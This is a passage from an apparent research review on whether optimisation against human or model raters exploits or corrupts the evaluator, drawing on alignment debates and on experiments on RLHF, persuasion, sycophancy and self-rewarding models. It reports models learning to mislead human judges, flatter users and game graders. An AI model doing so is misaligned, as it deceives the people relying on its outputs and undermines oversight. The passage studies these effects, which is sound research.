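Developers can also bring the motive back unintentionally. Suppose they train ten versions of a one-round system, give each its own rater for a month, and keep the version with the highest average rating. They will tend to keep one that lowered its rater's standards, even though no version planned to.

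One way to protect the person is to keep the search's outputs away from her. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's later claim that human operators are "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", considers training a reward model on people's ratings of a fixed collection of outcomes, perhaps drawn from news reports and fiction. The search then can't affect the raters. But the dialogue adds that the system will learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead, as the search did with the town's frozen model.

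### Judging one step at a time

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and took it as a reason to work on debate, which might let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they otherwise could. He expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped it would work long enough to help find a more scalable method. He said he had no strong view on whether that hope was justified.

The commenter William_S proposed a tighter restriction, in which the system may output only single steps of a mathematical proof and a person judges each step without seeing the earlier ones. He wouldn't expect the rating to go wrong in the way Yudkowsky describes, because a harder theorem needs more steps but not more complicated ones, so the person's task stays simple. Because she never sees the earlier steps, they also can't build up a mood or a false picture that carries over to the next one.

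This is convincing in mathematics, where a computer can do the checking anyway. William_S thought it hard to know whether arguments on other subjects would divide in the same way. Ngo discusses a problem that had already appeared in debate experiments, where the researcher Beth Barnes found that debaters could construct misleading arguments that seemed impossible to refute without examining every step. The result didn't discourage Ngo much, because the test questions were physics problems so counterintuitive that they sometimes confused people with doctorates in the subject, and the debaters couldn't appeal to experiments.

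Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to a comparison that supporters of debate often make with the board game Go, in which a win by a strong player is good evidence about who had the better position. Steiner pointed out that no move in Go can change the layout of the board so that the opponent is unable to win. In a debate, the judge is part of the board, and an argument that changes how she judges may leave the other side unable to win. If designers first had to repair every such weakness in people, he argued, the benefit would come from the repairs, and debate would add only a search for approval. Judging each step separately answers this objection to the extent that each step is too small to change the judge, which would have to be tested.

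### Searching no harder than a person would

Another reply is to limit the search. A commenter with the username Ofer described an argument that developers don't need a system strong enough to break its operator. Developers could instead train a system to perform at roughly human level and run many copies. Each sentence the system produced would then put no more pressure on the judge than a sentence from a human colleague.

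The limit has to apply to all the copies together. If a thousand copies each write a report and the officer sees only the one with the highest predicted rating, that report comes from a search a thousand times as wide as one copy's.

Ofer raised the argument to question it. Getting a network to perform at human level while doing what its operators want may be harder than getting it to earn the highest rating by breaking the operator, because the first is a much narrower target. He quoted a related point that Yudkowsky had made in an exchange with Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. In the exchange, which Yudkowsky's institute MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that building a Go program that beats the historical master Shuusaku would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter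 than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because an exact imitator needs every ability of what it imitates as well as its own.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. Yudkowsky worries about inexact imitations, whose safety depends largely on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would still be fairly safe, but one that merely passed as human under inspection might differ from him in any way that people can't detect, including dangerous ways.

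Christiano agreed that nobody should rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to train imitators that made many mistakes but were not searching for anything harmful, with smarter systems overseeing them. These imitators would only have to avoid certain kinds of error rather than copy a person exactly, but the approach would still require a way to recognise those errors. Christiano described both the oversight and the reliability it would need as hard problems.

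### How rare is a damaging message?

Neither side of this exchange says how much search a person can withstand. In 2016 Christiano proposed measuring the security of a person or system by how hard it is to find an attack, meaning an input that makes them behave badly. For a person in conversation, an attack is a sequence of messages that makes them stop cooperating. Cooperating includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions.

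To put a number on the difficulty, Christiano imagines that someone asks him for a random query. Sometimes he types random characters, and sometimes he asks about an event in his life. About half the time he thinks of a larger question and picks one of the smaller questions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

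k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A query with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves that chance.

Length alone can make a particular message very improbable. If each word were a choice among only 100 equally likely ones, any given 20-word message would have a complexity of about 133 bits, however harmless it was. Christiano also defines the complexity of a source that sends many different queries. It is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries, where η(Q) is the probability that the source sends Q. A source that matches µ exactly has a complexity of zero. If the source makes some query a thousand times likelier than it is under µ, and no query more than that, its complexity is about 10 bits. On this definition, complexity measures how strongly something has selected the queries.

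Christiano's estimate assumes that the person under attack is a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist, briefed on every danger others can think of. Someone who invents a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces roughly 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guesses that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. The ten people's queries would then be equivalent to 20 million to 2 billion random ones, so a test equivalent to 100 million seems practical. He would be surprised if it found an attack on a careful person.

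Overall, he said he would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10³⁰, but he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. In bits of selection (log₂ of the number of queries), he was comfortable with about 27, uncomfortable with about 100, and unsure about the range between. Best-of-n over 60,000 queries drawn from µ would apply at most 16 bits. This limit doesn't apply to a system that composes its messages deliberately, because it can produce a particular 133-bit message with certainty, however few drafts it writes.

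These figures are one researcher's intuitions, and Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one. Testing can support the lower figure. If 100 million random queries contained no attack, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million queries are attacks. The upper figure can't be tested in practice, because running 10³⁰ queries at 100 million a year would take 10²² years.

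The test might also miss subtler corruption. An officer who has picked up a false belief about steel from a message is still honest and still follows instructions, so the message doesn't count as an attack. Reading 200,000 strange queries also changes a person, so the test would no longer be examining the person it was meant to examine.

### Splitting large queries into safe ones

Christiano proposed making attacks harder by having a group answer queries that no single member reads in full. He calls this security amplification. If the group can split any large query until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack that works on one person, no member ever reads an attack. Developers then train a model to imitate the group, form a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. Christiano hopes each round makes the simplest successful attack more complex, until nobody can find one.

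Splitting can reduce complexity because a small question may come from many large ones. "When did this happen?" could be part of asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it followed from the Spanish flu. Suppose each large query splits into N pieces. About half the time, the random procedure picks a larger query and then one of its pieces, so

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

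where the sum covers every larger query Qᵢ that could have produced the piece Q′. With 16 pieces, 2N is 32, which is 5 bits. A piece is therefore simpler than the original query as long as it discards at least about 5 bits of information about what that query was.

The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Suppose the original query has a complexity of 60 bits, anything under 40 is safe, and each query splits into 16. If each piece could have come from 1,024 equally likely larger queries, complexity falls by at least 5 bits per level, so four levels are enough, with 65,536 pieces at the bottom. If each piece could have come from only 64 larger queries, complexity is guaranteed to fall by only 1 bit per level, and getting below 40 could take 20 levels and about 10²⁴ pieces. Training a model to imitate the group after each round is meant to avoid carrying out the whole tree every time. In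 the exchange that MIRI published, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method, because less careful competitors would overtake it.

In one of his examples, a person fails on reading the words "not playing solitaire". In a group, one member sees "not", another sees "playing" and a third sees "solitaire". The others work with labels, such as "the claim that person 1 is not doing activity 2", so nobody reads the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the group to reproduce it, and the members can make that harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

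The group could treat an argument in the same way, with members judging whether one labelled claim follows from two others without being swayed by the whole argument. Christiano saw a possible limit to this approach. An argument might convince a person, convince her again when she reviewed a summary of her reasoning, and keep convincing her at every further level of review, so that splitting it up would never remove its effect. He wasn't sure such an argument should be called an attack.

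The plan assumes that every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones, that every query below k⁰ is safe, and that a group of cooperative people cooperates as a whole. Yudkowsky attacked the last assumption, arguing that if each member handles a fragment and nobody understands the group's overall plan, the members' good intentions can't guide it. The group might even end up searching for its own members' approval, which would bring back the original problem. Christiano accepted that this could happen and said his method works only if the group can become more capable without such a search.

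Splitting also makes the group less capable. A good translator uses the whole sentence, and often can't explain how. If no member may read more than a few words, translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may be able to do little more than look up words in a dictionary. Christiano accepted that the original person would in effect become an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries, but he hoped that enough copies could still work out anything else they needed.

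Wei Dai thought the overseer would also lose the qualities that make it trustworthy. Understanding what someone means by a request, and what they would object to, depends partly on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer without that knowledge would be too literal and wouldn't notice its own misunderstandings. If the group tried to learn these things from outside experts, large queries could corrupt the experts, and small queries would again leave out what the group needed to learn. Christiano answered that such an overseer could make mistakes and still remain open to correction. He later added a note to his 2016 proposal that this way of splitting queries clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

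### Building an agent that doesn't chase ratings

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that all such attempts to strengthen the judge start from a mistake. He was criticising any design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part or a person grades them, and the agent's whole aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Even when both parts work as intended, the agent aims for high grades and pursues the task only as a means to them. It will therefore look for plans that fool the grader. The designers have built an agent that works against them, and they must then defend the grader from it.

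Turner imagines a mother who makes one child care about whatever she would evaluate as working hard, and a second child care about working hard itself. At first they behave alike. As the first child comes to understand his mother better, he notices that she rates plans more highly when they involve the gym teacher she has a crush on, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. Eventually he discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child never looks for such tricks, because fooling his mother wouldn't get any work done.

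Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an agent of this kind, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the agent. He thought the problem was much milder for an agent choosing from a small set of actions. If the agent could write even three paragraphs of English, he expected it to find seriously harmful options. Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

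Turner's argument is more about exploiting an evaluator than damaging one. In many of these designs, the grader is a prediction of what someone would say, such as how Albert Einstein would rate a plan after long thought. A search can exploit that prediction without affecting any living person. The High-Rated Sentence Producer is a special case because a real person reads every result. Turner's proposal would help there by removing the system's incentive to look for sentences that impair her.

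The second child still has to evaluate his own plans, and his evaluations can be wrong. A commenter suggested that he might read popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that a sensible agent would try to avoid its own errors, whereas the first child looks for his mother's. Another critic described an AI that values diamonds and runs many diamond factories. A tiny gain in efficiency is worth a lot to it, so it has to decide how much impurity a diamond may contain. As it looks for more efficient methods, it also searches for weak points in its own idea of a diamond. Turner's distinction holds when an agent considers a few plans and picks a good one, but becomes less clear as the agent searches harder for the best plan by its own standards.

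The larger difficulty is producing the second child. Developers who train a system on human ratings reinforce whatever people rate highly, including what they rate highly by mistake. Turner answers that rewards during training shape an agent's habits without necessarily becoming its goal, and that the resulting values needn't be perfect. One speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* expects instead that a system strongly optimised for human ratings would end up pursuing the rating process itself. If so, training would tend to produce the first child.

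Turner's approach therefore moves part of the problem from the agent's planning to its training, and may make that part easier. A training process that reinforces some of what a system happens to do is probably a weaker search against the judge than a highly capable agent trying to fool her, and she would see fewer messages designed to mislead. But someone still has to check which kind of agent the training has produced. While the mother is smarter than her child, either kind of child works hard and behaves well, so the child's behaviour gives her little evidence about which kind she has.

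## What has been measured in people

Experiments can test parts of Yudkowsky's prediction about people. Most measure whether an AI misled the participants, but few include the ordinary questions needed to tell whether it also damaged their judgement.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers then marked answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each, and ten students did the same for programs, with ten minutes for each. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

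| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve in any of the three cases. In a pilot, the judges had checked programs mostly by running a few simple tests, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, even though those tests weren't used in its training. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

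In Wen and colleagues' study, the same people marked both sets of outputs, and their error rate was higher on the trained model's. This is exploitation, for the same reason as when Zhou's frozen judge accepted more of the later wrong answers, although Wen and colleagues describe it as training that weakens people's ability to evaluate. The training never used these people's marks. The models learned to satisfy a substitute for human judgement, and what they learned worked on people too.

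People may miss such errors even with more time and internet access. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each choice. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

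When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. They were not simply deferring to GPT-4, because they moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones. The experiment shows that checking can make people more confident in a wrong answer, which matters for any plan that relies on people to correct their own errors. It doesn't show that participants who were misled on one question then did worse on the next.

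### Opinions that shift and mostly shift back

Persuasion trials come closer to testing for lasting change, because some contact people again weeks or months later. One also used a search to choose what to say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models about political issues and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

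Choosing the best of 12 replies increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points for open models, and took one small model from about 6 points to about 9. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. This is a weak search, at about 3.6 bits of selection per reply, yet it also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, since a model told to make up information made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

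A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. That follow-up tested GPT-4o without the reward model, so it didn't measure whether the effects last longer when the reward model selects the replies.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, whom the models beat by 4.6 points. Between five and ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

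The models' advantage over people seems to have come from how much information they could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports the objection that a system can outperform people without having found a special weakness in its audience. The audience did have an ordinary weakness, though, because whether participants felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

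Persuasion can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour in experiments where models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to a model raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

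These trials show that a short conversation can change a person's state, and that most of the change fades. They don't show corruption, because political opinions have no agreed correct answer, so a change in opinion can't be called a loss of reliability. The trials also didn't test whether people became worse at judging other claims.

The fading is also less reassuring for someone who evaluates a system's outputs every week. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains after a month. If shifts simply added up, monthly conversations would eventually move the opinion about 17 points from where it began, and weekly ones about 52. People would probably move less each time, but neither follow-up measured the effect of a system arguing the same point every week.

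### Flattery

Yudkowsky's argument depends on outputs that harm judgement while earning high ratings, and flattery could do both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined themselves as the person most human readers thought was in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Each participant got either a flattering response or one that could include disagreement.

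On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering response rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.0 points for the imagined dispute and 1.0 for the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5 and 0.5 points. But they rated the flattering response about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Optimising for approval would therefore tend to produce flattery, even if changing the user's judgement was not part of the objective.

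Cheng and colleagues measured these effects in the same session, and only on the dispute under discussion. They compared flattery with disagreement, so part of the difference may have arisen because disagreement made people less sure of themselves. The result is best read as showing that flattery exploited people's taste for agreement and changed their belief about one event. The study did not test whether participants would judge a stranger's dispute any worse the next day.

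A longer experiment was better designed to answer that question, but it measured how people experience other people's company, not how well they judge. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The effect described in the title might change whom people ask for a second opinion.

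### Errors that people pick up

The best evidence of corruption comes from simpler tasks with known answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. They trained an AI on the answers of 50 people, who had said "more sad" 53% of the time. The AI amplified this bias and classified 65% of the sets as more sad.

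New participants first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, for 300 more sets, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Among their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer to that set, the share of "more sad" rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Another group, which saw other people's answers instead, showed no such increase.

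These participants got worse on fresh, ordinary items, so this is corruption as defined here. It affected only one kind of judgement, and the experiment measured it while the AI was still giving its answers.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When those people later worked without the AI, they made the same errors.

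The same researchers later tested whether warning people that AI can be wrong would protect them. In the third experiment of Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 165 people classified 60 images with a biased AI's help and then 25 alone, while 78 others worked alone throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people who had received the AI's help still made more errors than those who had not. The task was easy to do correctly without help, because people only had to see which of two colours of cell was more common.

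Both sets of experiments resemble the case of the council officer and the "eleven more years", except for the source of the errors. Vicente and Matute built the errors into their AI, and Glickman and Sharot's AI learned its bias from people's answers. Neither AI was optimised to produce outputs that people would rate highly. The experiments show that an AI's repeated errors can spread to a person's later judgements, but they do not show that stronger optimisation makes this worse.

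### Skills that fade or never form

An AI that is nearly always right might still make people worse at judging if they stop practising. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. A chatbot argued for the right answer, and the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong. Its help raised accuracy by about 21 points. But when participants judged new items alone straight afterwards, they scored 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, because they missed more of the fakes.

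Participants' scores at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting decline. Tiredness or short-term reliance on the chatbot could explain the larger drop. The study also had no group that worked without the chatbot, so boredom with the task could have produced the same pattern.

Experiments comparing people with and without AI access have found harm to learning. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than students who never had access, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which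 354 people solved fraction problems. After the researchers removed the AI without warning, the people who had been using it did worse than the others and gave up more readily.

A student who scores lower than her classmates may have learned less than they did rather than lost any ability. The distinction matters for evaluators, who usually start out competent. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews some evidence about experienced workers. In one study of several hospitals, the share of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could account for the fall. Trattner also cites an experiment on a decision-making task that found no loss of skill after AI help.

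### Images altered to fool machines

Altered images can partly test whether people have hidden weaknesses like the one behind the Rowhammer attack. Researchers can make a machine classifier mistake an elephant for a clock by changing an image so slightly that a person would barely notice. If the same changes had no effect on people, such weaknesses might be unique to machines.

Images altered to fool computer vision systems also have some effect on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested people who saw altered images only briefly. In one condition both available answers were wrong, and the alteration still pushed people towards the one it was designed to suggest, which rules out the explanation that the changes merely made the images harder to see. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023)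 reports that work from 2018 found a fall of about 10% in people's accuracy when images were shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds. The usual explanation is that a brief display leaves the brain no time to re-examine the image. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle alterations made for machines influence people's choices.

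Other results suggest that people and machines have little in common in how they classify adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with machines was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. After the researchers controlled for which images they used and which answers people could choose from, agreement fell almost to chance.

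These are all mild cases of exploitation. None of the experiments showed that people saw ordinary images less accurately afterwards. But the researchers made the alterations using only machine classifiers, so a search can find inputs that mislead people without having access to any person. Keeping a search away from human raters therefore doesn't guarantee that its results will be harmless to the people who later see them.

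### What a direct test would need

A direct test for corruption would measure the accuracy of three groups of people before and after a task, on questions unrelated to it. The first group would rate outputs that a strong search had selected to win approval, the second would rate ordinary outputs from the same model, and the third would spend the time on something else. If only the first group got worse, the selection would be the cause. If the first two groups both got worse, the cause would more likely be rating AI outputs in general.

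Trattner supplies much of the remaining design, although his own question is what people learn from AI help with fact-checking:

- Assign people to groups at random, and count those who drop out, in case the worst affected are the likeliest to leave.
- Rotate the sets of questions between people, so that a harder set at the end doesn't look like a decline.
- Test people again after a week or two without the AI, to separate lasting change from tiredness.
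- Include questions at several distances from the original task, such as the same subject with a different kind of evidence, and a different subject altogether.

Overall accuracy could stay the same even if the judge has been damaged. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones before the experiment, and 90% and 40% after it. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, she scores 75% both times. But she has become more trusting, so if a search produced mostly wrong answers, she would now accept more of them. Researchers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

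Such a study would also need enough people. Suppose participants average 70% on 40 questions and their ability has a standard deviation of 8 points. Researchers would then need about 75 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups' final scores, and about 1,800 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

Nobody appears to have run this test. The closest experiments each have some of its parts:

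| Experiment | Accuracy tested before and after | Comparison group without AI | Tested again days later | AI optimised for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Glickman and Sharot | Yes | Yes, with human partners | No | No |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026 | Only after | Yes | No | No |
| Rani and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trattner's example | Yes | Yes, practising with sources | Yes | No |

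The last row is a study of health claims that Trattner uses to illustrate his method. It assigned 552 American adults to one of two AI assistants or to practice with sources, and 474 returned about eight days later to judge 16 new claims without AI. The comparison between the assistants was inconclusive. Both assistants gave only correct answers, so the study couldn't have shown the effect of a misleading assistant.

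None of the five studies tested people on unrelated subjects. Wen and colleagues' experiment would need the fewest changes to do this, because it already has outputs that training made more convincing but not more correct. Researchers could give some judges only those outputs and others only the untrained model's, and test both groups on unrelated questions before they start judging and a week after they finish.

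## When the evaluator is a model: shared weights and contaminated training data

Researchers can copy a model evaluator, expose one copy to optimisation and keep the other unchanged for comparison. They can't do this with a person, so model evaluators allow much cleaner tests of corruption. Optimisation can change a model evaluator in two ways. If the policy and the judge share weights, every update to the policy also updates the judge. If they are separate models, the judge changes when developers retrain it on data that the policy produced.

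### A model that trains on its own verdicts

In self-rewarding optimisation, one model writes answers, marks them and learns from the marks. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four open models with roughly three to eight billion parameters. Each round went as follows:

1. The model writes five answers to each question.
2. The same model, now with a judging prompt, marks each answer, for example as safe or unsafe.
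3. For each question, the software pairs a higher-marked answer with a lower-marked one.
4. Training makes the higher-marked answer more likely relative to the other, and the updated model writes and judges in the next round.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a reference grader and measured two quantities. Answer quality is the average mark that the reference grader gives the model's answers:

AQ = E[o(x, y)]

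Self-reward fidelity is how closely the model's own marks agree with the reference grader's on those answers:

SRF = E[1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|]

Here x is a question, y is an answer from the current model, o is the reference mark and r is the model's own mark. Both marks are between 0 and 1. If every mark is exactly 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two marks agree.

Fidelity depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge calls every answer safe. If 90 of 100 answers are safe, its fidelity is 90%, and if only 40 are, its fidelity is 40%, although the judge hasn't changed. A fall in fidelity is therefore not enough to establish that the judge has been corrupted.

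Llama-3.1-8B, trained on safety questions, began with answer quality of 89.9% and fidelity of 84.8%. Three ordinary rounds of training raised these to 92.2% and 91.1%. The training was then repeated with some of the model's correct marks reversed before the first update. Reversing 5% lowered initial fidelity to 80.6%, and answer quality ended only 0.3 points above its starting level. With 10% reversed, answer quality fell by 6.1 points. With 15% reversed, initial fidelity was 72.1% and answer quality fell by 13.3 points. So training clearly helped when initial fidelity was at least 84.8%, but its effect went from negligible to badly harmful as initial fidelity dropped from about 80.6% to 72.1%.

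That range differs between models. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8%. Its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds, although nobody had altered its marks or questions.

### Freezing the judge in one of two matched runs

False marks can harm a policy even if the judge never changes, so Zhu and colleagues compared a changing judge with a frozen one. For the first update at each level of false marks, both runs used the same starting model, questions, answers, altered marks and random seeds, so they reached essentially the same model. The researchers altered no marks after that update. The frozen judge was a saved copy of the original model, and the policy it marked kept training and writing new answers. The table shows changes in answer quality, in percentage points.

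| Initial fidelity | All three rounds, self-judge | After the first update, self-judge | After the first update, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the false marks caused a loss of only about half a point in the update that used them, and changes in the judge caused the rest. At 17.0%, the first update alone caused a loss of about 30 points.

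The team found the same pattern when they left the marks alone and manipulated only the selection or wording of the training questions. When the model judged itself, answer quality fell after the first round by a further 12.9 points under one manipulation and 9.3 under the other. With a frozen judge, it rose by 0.3 and 1.6 points. Over six rounds of self-judging, it kept falling, to 41.4% and 25.6%. Fidelity ended close to answer quality in both cases, at 42.2% and 27.8%, as one would expect if the judge approved almost everything.

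After the first update, the only planned difference between the paired runs was whether the judge's weights could change, so this is good evidence of corruption. It is weaker evidence about strong optimisation, because the search chose among only five candidates per question, which is at most 2.3 bits of selection. The quality of the marks decided the outcome here, since the same amount of search improved the judge when its marks were good enough to begin with. Over three ordinary rounds, fidelity rose to 91.1% with a changing judge and stayed at 84.8% with a frozen one. A stronger search might cause the same collapse indirectly, by collecting more answers that the judge overrates, but Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the search.

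### Why one update changes both roles

Training moves a model's weights in small steps, each against the gradient of some loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss for writing answers, and h the gradient of a loss for judging, which is low when the model's verdicts match the reference grader's. A step of size η against g changes the judging loss by approximately

−η⟨h, g⟩.

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product ⟨h, g⟩ is positive, and a step that improves the answers also improves the judge. A negative inner product means the step makes the judge worse. For example, if the inner product is −2 and the step size is 0.01, the judging loss rises by about 0.02.

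This approximation holds only for small steps. Zhu and colleagues prove that if ⟨h, g⟩ is at most −γ, for some positive γ, the judging loss rises for every step size below 2γ/(β‖g‖²), where β limits how fast the judging gradient can change. In their measurements, gradients from accurately marked answers mostly agreed with h, while gradients from training on manipulated questions tended to oppose it. Accurate marks therefore tend to improve the judge and its marks in the next round, while bad marks can make both worse. The proof covers only one step. Proving that the decline continues would require showing how the judge's accuracy in one round affects the direction of the gradient in the next, which the paper leaves for later work.

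Sharing weights between the writer and the judge may cause trouble even when every mark is right. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained one small set of added weights to write, compare and repair programs. They got the marks by running the programs, so a bad judge couldn't contaminate them. After five rounds, this model's outputs had moved about 34 times as far from the original model's as the outputs of a model trained only to write programs had. It solved 77.1% of the problems in a separate test on the first attempt, while the writing-only model and the original each solved 79.6%. The gap is about four problems out of 164, from one run of each kind, and most of the extra training was on repairing programs. The study is better evidence that the writer drifted than that a judge was damaged.

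### Protecting the judge's verdicts

Zhu and colleagues' defence limits how much each update can alter the model's verdicts. They choose 16 question-and-answer pairs as probes. For each probe they compute a verdict score, which is the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe". At the start of each round, the gradients of these scores identify the directions in which a change to the weights would shift the verdicts. During training, the method removes half of each update's movement in those directions:

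Δ′ = Δ − ½QQᵀΔ

Here Δ is the original update and QQᵀΔ is its component in the protected directions. The rest of the update is applied in full and, to a first approximation, does not change the 16 scores.

On manipulated questions, the defence raised final answer quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points across the four models under the standard self-rewarding method. In ordinary training, it lowered the three stronger models' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B, which had collapsed without any manipulation, finished at 45.4% without the defence and 84.4% with it, which was still below its starting point.

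The defence can't distinguish changes that improve the judge's verdicts from changes that worsen them. The team checked the movement it removed against a fixed set of labelled answers. On manipulated questions, 76% of that movement (by squared size) would have made the judge less accurate, and 15% would have made it more accurate. In ordinary training the figures were 40% and 45%, so the defence removed slightly more helpful movement than harmful. Because the answers were fixed, these figures reflect changes in the judge alone, unlike fidelity. They only estimate the effects of small steps, though, so testing the judge's accuracy on the same answers before and after training would be more direct.

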